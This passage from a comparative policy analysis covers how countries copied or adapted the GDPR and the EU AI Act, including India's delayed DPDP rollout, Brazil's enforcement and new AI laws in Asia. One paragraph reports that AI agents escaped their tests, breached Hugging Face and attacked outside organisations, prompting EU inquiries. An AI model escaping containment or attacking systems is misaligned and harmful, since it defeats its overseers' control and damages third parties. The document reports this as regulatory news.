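| Singapore, 2020 | Those likely to cause significant harm, or affecting 500 people or more | Three calendar days after the company finds that the breach qualifies |
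| Brazil, 2024 regulation | Those that may cause relevant risk or damage | Three working days |
| Chile, 2024 | Those with a reasonable risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Indonesia, 2022 | All | Three days |
| India, 2023 Act and 2025 rules | All | At once, with details within 72 hours |
| EU proposal, 2025 | Those likely to cause a high risk | 96 hours |

Thailand and Nigeria come closest to copying the rule that the Commission now considers too strict. Indonesia and India kept the rule's deadline but made its threshold stricter. Brazil and Singapore had a threshold similar to the EU's proposed one years before the EU proposed it.

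Singapore seems not to have learned from European breach reports, although it passed its breach notification rules late enough to do so. Its regulator had already proposed a 72-hour reporting deadline and a threshold of 500 people in a public consultation in July 2017, ten months before the GDPR applied. Neither figure can have been based on European results. The deadline was probably borrowed from the GDPR's text, and the threshold was Singapore's own.

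If the EU relaxes its 72-hour deadline, some of the countries that copied it will find it easier than others to do the same. Thailand, Kenya and Nigeria wrote the deadline into their Acts, so their legislatures would have to amend it. Brazil and India left the deadline to regulations, which officials can amend on their own.

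## What happened after the laws were passed

A government that learned little from Europe before passing its law can still learn afterwards. It can postpone the law's duties, amend them, or let a regulator adjust them case by case. India, Brazil and several other countries have done at least one of these since 2018. But a delay can also mean that a government has nobody to enforce the law or is in no hurry to do so.

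### India's three-step start

India's Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023 without a starting date, and the government took 27 months to set one. It published the detailed rules and a timetable on 13 November 2025, as DLA Piper's *Data Protection in India* and Taxscan's *Centre Notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* describe.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, including the choice of its members |
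| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Nearly everything else, including notice, consent, security, breach reports and customers' rights |

If the baker in Mumbai loses her customer list before 13 May 2027, the Act does not yet oblige her to tell anyone.

The government's press office explained in *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (PIB, 2025) that the eighteen-month wait would give organisations time to adjust their systems. The EU had allowed a little longer, two years, for the same reason. European firms had the final text and a working national authority for that whole period, whereas Indian firms spent the first 27 months after enactment without knowing, for example, how soon they would have to report a breach. Enactment to full effect takes 45 months in India, compared with 25 for the GDPR.

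According to PIB, the ministry held meetings in seven cities and received 6,915 comments on the draft rules, which "played a key role" in the final version. PIB does not name any change that resulted from them.

The rules partly respond to European experience. Companies must give people a separate notice that explains the specific purpose of collecting their data, which would stop a firm from hiding its advertising plans in general terms of service. However, a clearer notice does not address the manipulative designs that the European banner studies found.

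The consent manager, a more original idea, is a company that runs one platform on which a person can give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations. A woman in Mumbai who has ordered from a bakery, a pharmacy and three shopping sites could see all five consents in one app and cancel the pharmacy's. If enough companies connect to these platforms, she would be better off than Europeans, who still answer banners site by site. Six days after India published its rules, the European Commission published a proposal with a similar aim, which would let browsers store people's cookie choices. India probably did not get the idea from Europe's troubles. Its central bank had issued rules in 2016 for similar intermediaries, which pass on people's financial data with their permission, and the government had put consent managers in its 2019 bill.

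### A Board with no members

The second step began on time on 14 November 2026, when the ministry announced that companies could apply to become consent managers and its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, launched a website for applications. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees (a little over $200,000), and that the Data Protection Board will assess them.

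The Data Protection Board of India had no chairperson or members. A ministry official told a reporter that the government had not yet settled the appointments (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The ministry had advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, giving candidates 30 days to apply. In *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) asked whether the Board was ready for the companies that wanted to register with it.

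The vacancies also affect litigants. Chaudhary (2026) wrote in *India's Data Protection Board* that Indian courts were increasingly referring litigants to the Board, which existed in law but was "absent in fact".

The Board's budget follows a similar pattern. These figures, converted to millions of rupees, come from an Indian parliamentary committee's review of the ministry's spending plans for 2026–27.

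| Financial year | Ministry asked for | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2025–26 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 200 | 100 | Not yet set | Not yet reported |

The ministry told the committee that it had spent nothing because the rules were not ready. That is a weak excuse, since the ministry writes the rules. It also cited a shortage of people skilled in data protection, the need to build computer systems for complaints, and the poor preparation of small firms and startups. The shortage is believable in a country that has never had such a regulator. But the rules on appointments took effect in November 2025, and the ministry waited almost six months to advertise the posts.

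In the same budget, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, received 2.69 billion rupees, nearly 27 times as much as the Board. It also got approval for 214 new posts. CERT-In is an established agency with many more tasks, so it should cost more, but the comparison strongly suggests that the Indian state could have staffed a five-person Board in three years if ministers had pressed for it. The committee asked the ministry to give the Board enough money and to report on its progress.

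In 2026 the government began to adjust the law with an order under a clause that lets it remove "difficulties" in applying the Act without going back to Parliament. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that the order clarifies the consent needed for children and people with disabilities, and the duty to carry out data audits. Those duties do not apply until May 2027, so problems in enforcing them cannot have prompted the order. The government was probably responding to questions from firms preparing to comply.

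India has also considered shortening its timeline. Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* describes a ministry proposal to bring forward the provision on "significant" data users, the companies that hold the most data or the most sensitive data. Starting with these companies is sensible, since they can afford it and their mistakes affect the most people. But they would have extra duties before the Board had anyone to enforce them.

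### The Supreme Court challenge

The most disputed clause in the Act took effect with the first step in November 2025. It amends the Right to Information Act of 2005, under which Indians can demand records from public bodies. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had no link to public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. Even then, they had to weigh whether the wider public interest justified disclosure. The new text exempts all information that "relates to personal information".

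A villager might ask for the list of people receiving housing grants because they suspect a local official has put relatives on it. The list clearly had to do with public activity under the old text, but under the new text an officer can refuse to release it because it contains names.

The government denies that it has closed this route. PIB points out that another section of the 2005 Act still allows a public body to release information when the public interest outweighs the harm, and argues that the amendment follows what courts were already doing. The petitioners reply that this section does not replace the safeguards that were removed. In practice, the villager, who used to face a limited exemption, now starts from a refusal and has to persuade the officer to use a discretionary power.

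Venkatesh Nayak, a campaigner for the right to information, filed the main petition on 2 February 2026. It also challenges the exemptions for police and state agencies, the government's power to demand information from companies, and the process for appointing the Board. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), on 16 February the court asked the government to respond, refused to suspend the Act, and referred the case to a larger bench.

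Others have since joined the challenge to the Act. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*, a law firm's account of the hearing on 7 August, describes a petition in which Geeta Sheshu argues that the Act departs from the Srikrishna committee's report. She also objects that the Act gives victims of a data breach no right to compensation and that the Board depends on the executive. Committees dominated by the government choose the Board's members, even though government bodies may appear before it. The judges said they would examine whether a law can ban the disclosure of personal information altogether. The government had not yet filed its reply.

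The journalists' complaint is the one most closely connected with Europe. The GDPR requires member states to exempt journalism where needed to protect free expression, and India's 2018 and 2019 texts also had a journalism exemption. The Act has none, so a reporter investigating a minister's property deals might have to notify the minister, get consent, and later erase the file on request. No European research on the GDPR had suggested that the press exemption was a mistake.

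In October 2026 an association of 21 news publishers, including companies owned by the Ambani and Adani business groups, filed its own petition. The court again declined to suspend the Act without hearing the government, and set the next hearing for 17 November (Roy and Chatterjee 2026, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*).

*India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) describes a petition by A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, against the Delhi police, who allegedly used live facial recognition, smart glasses and fingerprint collection on protesters at Jantar Mantar, the capital's main protest site. From May 2027 the police exemption will free this kind of processing from most of the Act's duties. Anandan concludes that the Act will have "nothing to say" about it. This is slightly too strong, because the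 duty to keep data secure will still apply, but a protester will have no right under the Act to learn what the police hold or to have it erased.

If the judges strike down any of these provisions, they will apply India's own constitutional standard. In 2017 the court held that any intrusion on privacy must rest on a law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. The GDPR similarly requires restrictions on privacy rights to be necessary and proportionate, so an Indian court could bring the Act closer to the GDPR without considering how the GDPR has worked.

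### Brazil's late start and first sanctions

Brazil's law, the LGPD, was due to take effect in February 2020. In December 2018, a measure by President Temer postponed it to August 2020, and in April 2020 the government tried to postpone it again, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. The Senate refused, and the law took effect in September 2020, two months before the data protection authority (ANPD) had any directors. Congress had separately postponed the ANPD's power to impose penalties until August 2021.

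The ANPD then needed almost two more years to issue its first fine. Under the LGPD, it could not fine anyone until it had consulted the public and adopted a method for calculating fines, which it did in February 2023. European authorities had imposed fines for four years before the EDPB drafted common guidelines on how to calculate them. Setting the method first gives companies more certainty, but Brazil's Congress chose this order in 2018, so it was not a response to inconsistent fines in Europe.

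In July 2023, Brazil issued its first data protection fine, 14,400 reais (about €2,700), to Telekall, a telemarketing firm that had offered lists of WhatsApp contacts to candidates in a local election. The fine was low because the firm was tiny, and the case was simple because the firm had no legal basis for using the contacts.

An IAPP review published after August 2024 counted seven sanction decisions by Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD. Only one, against Telekall, involved a private company, and most of the others involved public bodies. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, does not let the ANPD fine public bodies, though it can warn them or make them publicise the violation. Five decisions concerned failures to report data breaches properly, three concerned poor security, and three concerned a failure to cooperate with the ANPD, with some covering more than one violation.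 The count is about two years old, and IAPP noted that more cases were already under way.

Brazil's National Social Security Institute could not work out whose data had leaked in a 2022 incident. Because it could not write to the people affected, the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to announce the violation on its website. European regulators had been receiving too many reports of trivial breaches, whereas Brazil's first cases involved organisations that reported too little or not at all. If Brazil had relaxed its reporting rules in response to Europe's experience, it might have made this problem worse.

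The ANPD's largest cases began with orders to stop, which are quicker than fines. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to suspend its use of personal data to train AI, with a penalty of 50,000 reais (about €8,000) for each day it did not comply. The ANPD lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to a monitored plan that made it easier for people to object to the use of their data.

Europe was dealing with the same problem at the same time. On 14 June 2024, Meta had paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts at the request of the Irish regulator, and it did not start until May 2025. Brazil's order came 18 days after the European pause, so officials there may well have been watching, but Europe had no results for them to study yet. Brazil settled the matter in about two months, compared with eleven in Europe, partly because the ANPD could decide alone while Ireland sought a joint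 opinion from the EDPB. Europe's longer process also produced general guidance on AI training that other companies could use.

In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World (formerly Worldcoin) identity project, to stop paying Brazilians to have their irises scanned. Spain's authority had temporarily banned the company's scanning in March 2024, so the ANPD had a European decision to consult, but it raised a different objection. It reasoned that people who are paid for consent, especially poor people, may not be giving it freely. Spain had been more concerned with children and with people's inability to withdraw consent.

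Brazil's preference for orders also fits a European lesson. In 2021 an Irish parliamentary committee urged Ireland's regulator to order companies more often to stop processing data. Brazil had a domestic reason too. Its cap on fines is trivial for Meta, so stopping a service is the strongest measure the ANPD has against a large platform.

### Postponed and amended laws elsewhere

Thailand's legislature passed its law in February 2019, and most of its duties were to apply from May 2020. The government postponed them for most organisations to mid-2021 and then to June 2022, citing the pandemic and the many organisations that were not ready. Thailand used the delay to prepare, but did not rewrite the provisions that Europeans had found troublesome. Its committee imposed its first fine in August 2024, a total of 7 million baht (about €180,000) on an online retailer that had failed to appoint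 a data protection officer, protect its data or report a breach in time.

Saudi Arabia rewrote its law before it took effect. The 2021 version tightly restricted sending data abroad and was due to apply from March 2022. Companies objected to the draft regulations, and the regulator postponed the law by a year to consider their comments. In March 2023 the government amended the law, making transfers easier and adding legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing non-sensitive data. The law took effect that September, and firms had another year before enforcement began. The amended law is closer to the GDPR than the original in several respects. Of the postponements considered here, this is the clearest case of a government using the time to revise its law, but it learned from companies' reactions to its own draft. India had relaxed its localisation rules in a similar way.

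Sri Lanka passed its first data protection law in March 2022 and planned to apply the main duties three years later. It postponed them shortly before that date because the new authority and the organisations it would supervise needed more time. An amendment in October 2025 then removed the fixed date and let the minister decide when the duties would start. An open-ended delay is worse for companies than a long fixed one, because they can't plan when to spend money on compliance, and careless ones can assume they will never have to comply.

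Indonesia had not created the agency its law requires when its two-year transition ended in October 2024. Chile's law of December 2024, which replaced one from 1999, takes effect after two years, on 1 December 2026, so that the country has time to set up its first data protection agency.

Slow starts also predate the GDPR. South Africa's president signed a data protection law in November 2013, but most of it took effect only in July 2020, and the regulator could not enforce it until a year later. The delay began before GDPR enforcement existed, so South Africa cannot have chosen this pace in response to it.

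### Speed and resources compared with Europe

The table compares how many months each country took to issue its first fine. The figures are rounded, and the last column counts from the date when the regulator could first impose fines.

| Law | First fine | Months since enactment | Months since fines became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Second half of 2018 | At most 32 | At most 7 |
| China, 2021 | July 2022 | 11 | 9 |
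| Kenya, 2019 | December 2022 | 37 | 37 |
| Brazil, 2018 | July 2023 | 59 | 23 |
| Thailand, 2019 | August 2024 | 63 | 27 |
| South Africa, 2013 | July 2023 | 115 | 24 |
| India, 2023 | None | At least 45 | Not applicable |

Most later adopters were slower than Europe to enforce their laws. The exception is China, whose Cyberspace Administration was already powerful when the law passed. European authorities also existed long before the GDPR and had handled cases under the Directive for years, whereas Kenya, Brazil, Thailand and South Africa had to build a regulator first. In three of these four countries, the regulator issued its first fine about two years after it gained the power to do so. Ireland's well-established authority took about as long, fining the state's child and family agency in May 2020, partly because it had a long queue of large cases.

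Early fines are not always good ones. China's fine on Didi followed a security dispute over the company's listing in New York, and a court overturned Luxembourg's fine on Amazon. A regulator that takes two years to hire staff and adopt a procedure may lose fewer appeals later.

How Brazil's case count compares with Europe's depends on which European year is used. European authorities imposed roughly 70 fines per country in 2025, by the official count, while public trackers recorded about six per country in 2019, the GDPR's first full year. Brazil's seven decisions in a little more than a year are close to that early rate, but Brazil has nearly half as many people as the whole EU.

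European governments spent more on their data protection authorities as the GDPR came into force. The European Commission's 2020 review found that the authorities together had 42% more staff and 49% more money in 2019 than in 2016. Brazil's authority, the ANPD, began in late 2020 with 36 posts for a country of more than 200 million people. The government turned it into a full regulatory agency in September 2025 and created 200 specialist posts, partly because a new law on children's online safety had given it more work.

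India's Data Protection Board has a budget of about €1 million for 2026–27. Ireland, with about five million people, gave its Data Protection Commission around €28 million in 2024. The Board has a much narrower job, but it will have to receive reports of every data breach in a country of 1.4 billion people, which would be demanding even with Ireland's budget.

### Was the slow start a lesson?

There is a reasonable case for delaying the duties in a new law. A government that has watched Ireland's backlog might decide to build its regulator before imposing duties on companies, and India's timetable follows this order. Bhatt and Burman praised Brazil for a similar grace period. By delaying, Saudi Arabia avoided imposing transfer rules that it soon decided were too strict. Companies may also comply more cheaply when they have time to prepare.

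If the delays were a lesson from Europe, though, officials should have cited European experience and used the time to prepare. In the explanations described above, they cite the pandemic, unready firms or missing staff instead. Brazil did prepare fairly well after 2020, adopting its procedures and then its rules on breaches, data protection officers and transfers. Its earlier delay is harder to defend, because the president vetoed the creation of the authority and appointments were then slow, so nobody wrote guidance for two years.

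Weak capacity better explains most of the other delays, including Sri Lanka's open-ended postponement and Indonesia's missing agency. It also explains why China, which had an agency ready, moved much faster than countries without one. Lack of capacity overlaps with lack of will, however, because governments decide how much money a regulator gets and when to advertise its posts.

In India, lack of political will is hard to rule out. The government brought the limit on citizens' access to official records into force at once, but delayed most of companies' duties by eighteen months and left the Board's seats empty for at least a year. It may have had good reasons to leave them empty. Companies have few duties until May 2027, so the Board has had almost nothing to punish, and the government may want to choose the first members carefully because the Supreme Court is examining the selection process.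 But a Board appointed earlier could have used the time to prepare, as European regulators did. In the two years before the GDPR applied, their joint working party published guidelines on consent, portability, data protection officers and breach reports. If India's government fills the Board in December 2026, its members will have about five months to hire staff, register consent managers and prepare for the first breach reports.

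## How AI laws are following one another

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Council of the EU, in *Artificial intelligence act*, suggests that the Act could set a global standard, as the GDPR did for privacy. By the end of 2025, before most of the Act's duties had begun to apply, South Korea, Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam had passed AI laws, Brazil's Senate had approved a bill, and India had published guidelines instead of a law.

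### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do, a method that comes more from EU product safety law than from the GDPR. Suppose the French baker filters her e-mail for spam, puts a chatbot on her website and buys software that ranks job applicants. The spam filter carries minimal risk, so the Act adds no duties. The chatbot carries limited risk, and customers must be told that they are not talking to a person. The ranking software is high-risk because it affects people's access to work. The Act also bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly.

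A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as medical software, or because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. The provider, the company that develops the baker's ranking software, must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Before selling it, the provider must check that it meets these requirements, which is called a conformity assessment, and register it in a public database. The baker, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants about the software. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation.

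Under the EU's AI law, many providers assess their own systems, and only some need an independent body to do it. People outside Europe sometimes think the law is stricter. For example, Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a guide for companies, contrasts South Korea with the EU, which it describes as requiring extensive government evaluations before a tool can launch.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and power products such as chatbots. Their providers must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce risks such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control, and report serious incidents.

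### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency about chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
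| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

A baker's chatbot must already identify itself, but the company that sells her ranking software has another year before its main duties begin.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law, so companies were waiting for the standards before redesigning their products. The European Commission says it requested the standards from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and that the two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation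 (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Firms that had counted on a delay saved the money that others had already spent preparing on time.

The amending law's preamble cites "experience gathered" from the parts of the AI Act that already applied. For the high-risk rules, this was only experience of preparing, because nobody had yet been required to comply. Lawmakers used it to justify a delay, but it could not show whether the rules protect anyone. They had better evidence on staff training, because that duty had applied for more than a year. They replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, citing complaints from companies and data on the burden for small firms. The preamble does not identify the data, so outsiders cannot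 easily judge their quality.

### The first enforcement

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

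The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The most serious case so far involves two American companies whose AI agents escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

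*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies and, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The AI Act may not apply to the breaches, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

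Four months into enforcement, the Commission had not fined any model provider, so the AI Act's record resembles the GDPR's in September 2018. But the EU has avoided one cause of the GDPR's delays for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone supervises them and cases do not go through a one-stop-shop. National authorities will still supervise most high-risk systems.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed its framework act on AI on 26 December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. It combined 19 bills, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

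South Korea's AI Basic Act follows the EU in giving stricter duties to more consequential uses. Its "high-impact" list includes health care, hiring, loans, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. A company that offers a high-impact system must manage its risks, explain its results where technically feasible and provide human oversight. Companies must also tell users when a product uses generative AI, and developers of the most powerful models have safety duties. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, points out in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* that one system can fall under both the high-impact and the high-performance rules.

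South Korea's AI act leaves out the EU's list of banned AI practices. It sets the threshold for the most powerful models at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €18,000, which is too little to matter to a company the size of Google. Much of the act promotes industry by supporting research, training data and data centres. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the act and social security, describes it as a mixture of the European emphasis on rights and the American emphasis on growth that leans towards growth.

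*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that South Korean officials called the safety duties for powerful models a world first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months, though the Commission could not yet enforce them.

South Korea's government is giving companies at least a year before it investigates or fines them under its AI law, Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. A critical article published by IAPP quotes ministry papers that call the intended effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

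South Korea is unlikely to have taken the idea of a grace period from Europe's postponement, because the Korean plan came first. The Stimson Center reported a possible grace period in the September 2025 draft of the decree that implements South Korea's AI act. The Ministry of Science and ICT committed to at least one year when it opened the draft for comment on 12 November, and the European Commission proposed its own delay a week later. Korean officials could have noticed earlier that the European standards were late, but the reason they gave was that Korean companies needed time to prepare.

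### Japan

Japan's parliament passed an act to promote AI research and use on 28 May 2025. Unlike South Korea, Japan took almost nothing from the structure of the EU's AI Act, and its law has no risk categories, bans or fines. The law creates a strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved. Businesses must cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no penalty for refusing. A bakery in Osaka that uses software to rank job applicants has no new duties towards them, though employment and data protection law still apply.

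Japan's government argued that the country was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were uneasy about it. An official 2024 white paper reported that about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 56% in China and 46% in the United States. A government expert panel surveyed foreign rules, including the EU's. In its February 2025 report, it favored relying on existing laws and companies' own efforts, and adding binding rules only where those would not be enough.

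The panel had reasons for rejecting the European model, but it was not learning from results, because the AI Act's first bans had begun to apply only two days before the panel's report came out. Japan also had no reward for matching the AI Act. Unlike the GDPR, the Act has no adequacy procedure, so a Japanese company selling a high-risk system in Europe must meet European requirements whatever the law in Japan.

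### Kazakhstan and Vietnam

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect two months later. It is closer to the EU's model than South Korea's and Japan's laws are. It divides systems into three levels of risk and bans several practices that the EU also bans, including subliminally manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities and social scoring. People must also be able to tell when content is synthetic. The law is much shorter than the AI Act and has no equivalent to its detailed rules on general-purpose models.

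Tokayev presented AI as a way to modernise the economy. In September 2025 he called for Kazakhstan to become a fully digital country within three years and announced a ministry for AI. This goal explains why Kazakhstan wanted an AI policy, but not why its bans resemble Europe's. Emulation seems the most likely explanation for the bans, since hardly anyone could have measured the effects of such bans yet.

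Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, six months after passing a broader law on the digital technology industry that included a chapter on AI. The new law has three levels of risk. Providers classify their own systems, and high-risk ones need a conformity assessment, a requirement recognisably borrowed from the EU's AI Act. The prime minister decides which systems go on the high-risk list and can extend it without going back to the National Assembly. The law also sets up a fund for AI development and lets companies test products under relaxed rules.

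Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, but systems already in use have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in health care, education and finance. Nguyen Manh Hung, the minister responsible, presented it as a statement of national ambition as well as a set of controls. Vietnam had other models besides the EU's. In October 2025, its Ministry of Justice published a summary of South Korea's act, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea*. Vietnamese officials could therefore easily read about the Korean law, but the summary doesn't show that the drafters used it. South Korea's law had not yet taken effect, so there were no results to learn from.

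### Brazil's bill and India's guidelines

In Brazil, a Senate commission of legal experts reviewed the rules of many richer countries and reported in December 2022 with a draft AI law. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

The Brazilian Senate's text bans AI systems of "excessive risk" and imposes assessments and oversight on high-risk ones, much like the EU's AI Act. It also gives affected people rights, including to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a person review it, while the AI Act puts more weight on what providers must do before selling a product. A rejected job applicant would therefore find Brazil's version more like a data protection law. The data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate the regulators,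 and fines would have the same limits as in Brazil's data protection law (LGPD).

Brazil's senators added a requirement to pay authors whose work trains AI, which the AI Act does not include, and dropped social networks' recommendation systems from the high-risk list after political opposition. Neither change could have come from the AI Act's results, because no part of it applied until February 2025, after the senators had made these changes. Brazil seems to have learned from its own mistake in setting up its data protection authority, the ANPD. In December 2025 the government proposed a separate bill on the institutions that would supervise AI, which avoids the constitutional objection that led President Temer to veto the ANPD's creation in 2018.

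India published non-binding AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws on technology, data protection and consumers covered many of the risks. One of the guidelines' seven principles favours responsible innovation over cautionary restraint, other things being equal. The committee recommended a database of AI incidents, to gather evidence about harm in India, and a group of officials to coordinate policy.

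The guidelines allow for later legislation, so India is arguably the only one of the six that has designed a way to learn before regulating. However, its approach relies partly on the DPDP Act, most of which has yet to take effect. Since February 2026, platforms in India have also been legally required to label synthetic content.

### What evidence each government had

The table applies the first test, whether the evidence existed, to the date on which each text was settled.

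| Text | Settled | State of the AI Act at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Senate's version | 10 December 2024 | In force, but no duties applied |
| South Korea, act | 26 December 2024 | In force, but no duties applied |
| Japan, act | 28 May 2025 | Bans and staff training had applied for under four months |
| India, guidelines | 5 November 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models had applied for three months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them |
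| Kazakhstan, law | 17 November 2025 | As for India; the Commission proposed the delay two days later |
| Vietnam, law | 10 December 2025 | As for India, plus the proposed delay, which was three weeks old |

None of the six countries had evidence of how Europe's high-risk rules work in practice, and there will be none before 2028. Only Vietnam could have read the formal proposal to postpone them. But it was publicly known by the summer of 2025 that the technical standards were missing, so India and Kazakhstan could also have learned from Europe's preparations. Kazakhstan's short law and India's decision not to legislate avoid depending on such standards, but a preference for lighter rules and national priorities would explain those choices even if Europe had had no trouble.

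The countries differ on the second test, citation. Brazil's commission and Japan's panel studied the European approach, and South Korea's lawmakers knew of it as they worked. In 2022 Brazil's commission could cite only a proposed law, since the Council adopted its negotiating position that December. In 2024 and early 2025 the others could cite only the law's text or predictions about its effects. The public reasons in Japan, Kazakhstan and South Korea concern growth, national competitiveness and preparation time.

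The GDPR's record could have provided some of the missing evidence, but none of the reasons above relies on it. Where data protection law did shape an AI text, as in Brazil, drafters took institutions and penalties from it, not evidence of how well it had worked. South Korea's data protection law, as Yang notes, already gave people rights over automated decisions, so there was less need to write them into the new act.

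The order has also reversed, with South Korea and Vietnam applying duties for high-risk AI before the EU. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI have applied since January 2026, though without fines, and Vietnam's now cover new high-risk systems. The same duties begin in the EU in December 2027. If the ranking software discriminates against older applicants, the first authority to investigate it under an AI law may be in Seoul or Hanoi. European officials could learn from those cases before their own rules apply, provided that South Korea and Vietnam publish them.

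### The 2022 prediction

Two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, that companies were likely to apply some of the European rules worldwide and that other governments were likely to copy some. They thought large US technology companies with high-risk systems were particularly likely to apply the rules worldwide, because those firms earn a good deal in Europe and would find it costly to build separate products. The products they considered likely candidates for this included medical devices and software for managing workers.

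The forecast about governments has been fairly accurate for risk-based regulation. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Brazil's Senate adopted levels of risk, and South Korea adopted a list of consequential uses. The bans spread less widely, and the detailed requirements spread least. Japan and India, both large economies, declined to copy the structure at all. This pattern does not suggest that market pressure was decisive, since Japan sells far more technology to Europe than Kazakhstan does.

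The forecast about companies is harder to judge because it concerned high-risk systems, and the EU's requirements for those systems do not apply yet. Providers of hiring software, for example, have not yet had to decide whether to build a separate version for Europe.

General-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal hardly addressed, are the better test of the Brussels effect so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025. A model's safety testing covers every country where the company sells it, so European requirements can have effects elsewhere. But Meta refused to sign, and its licence for the Llama 4 models that process images excluded companies based in the EU. Companies can therefore separate the European market when they think compliance costs too much, whereas the Brussels effect depends on their finding this impractical.

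### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI. Colorado came closest to the European model in May 2024 with a law on high-risk systems, then in August 2025 postponed its start date. California passed a narrower law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety practices. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy.

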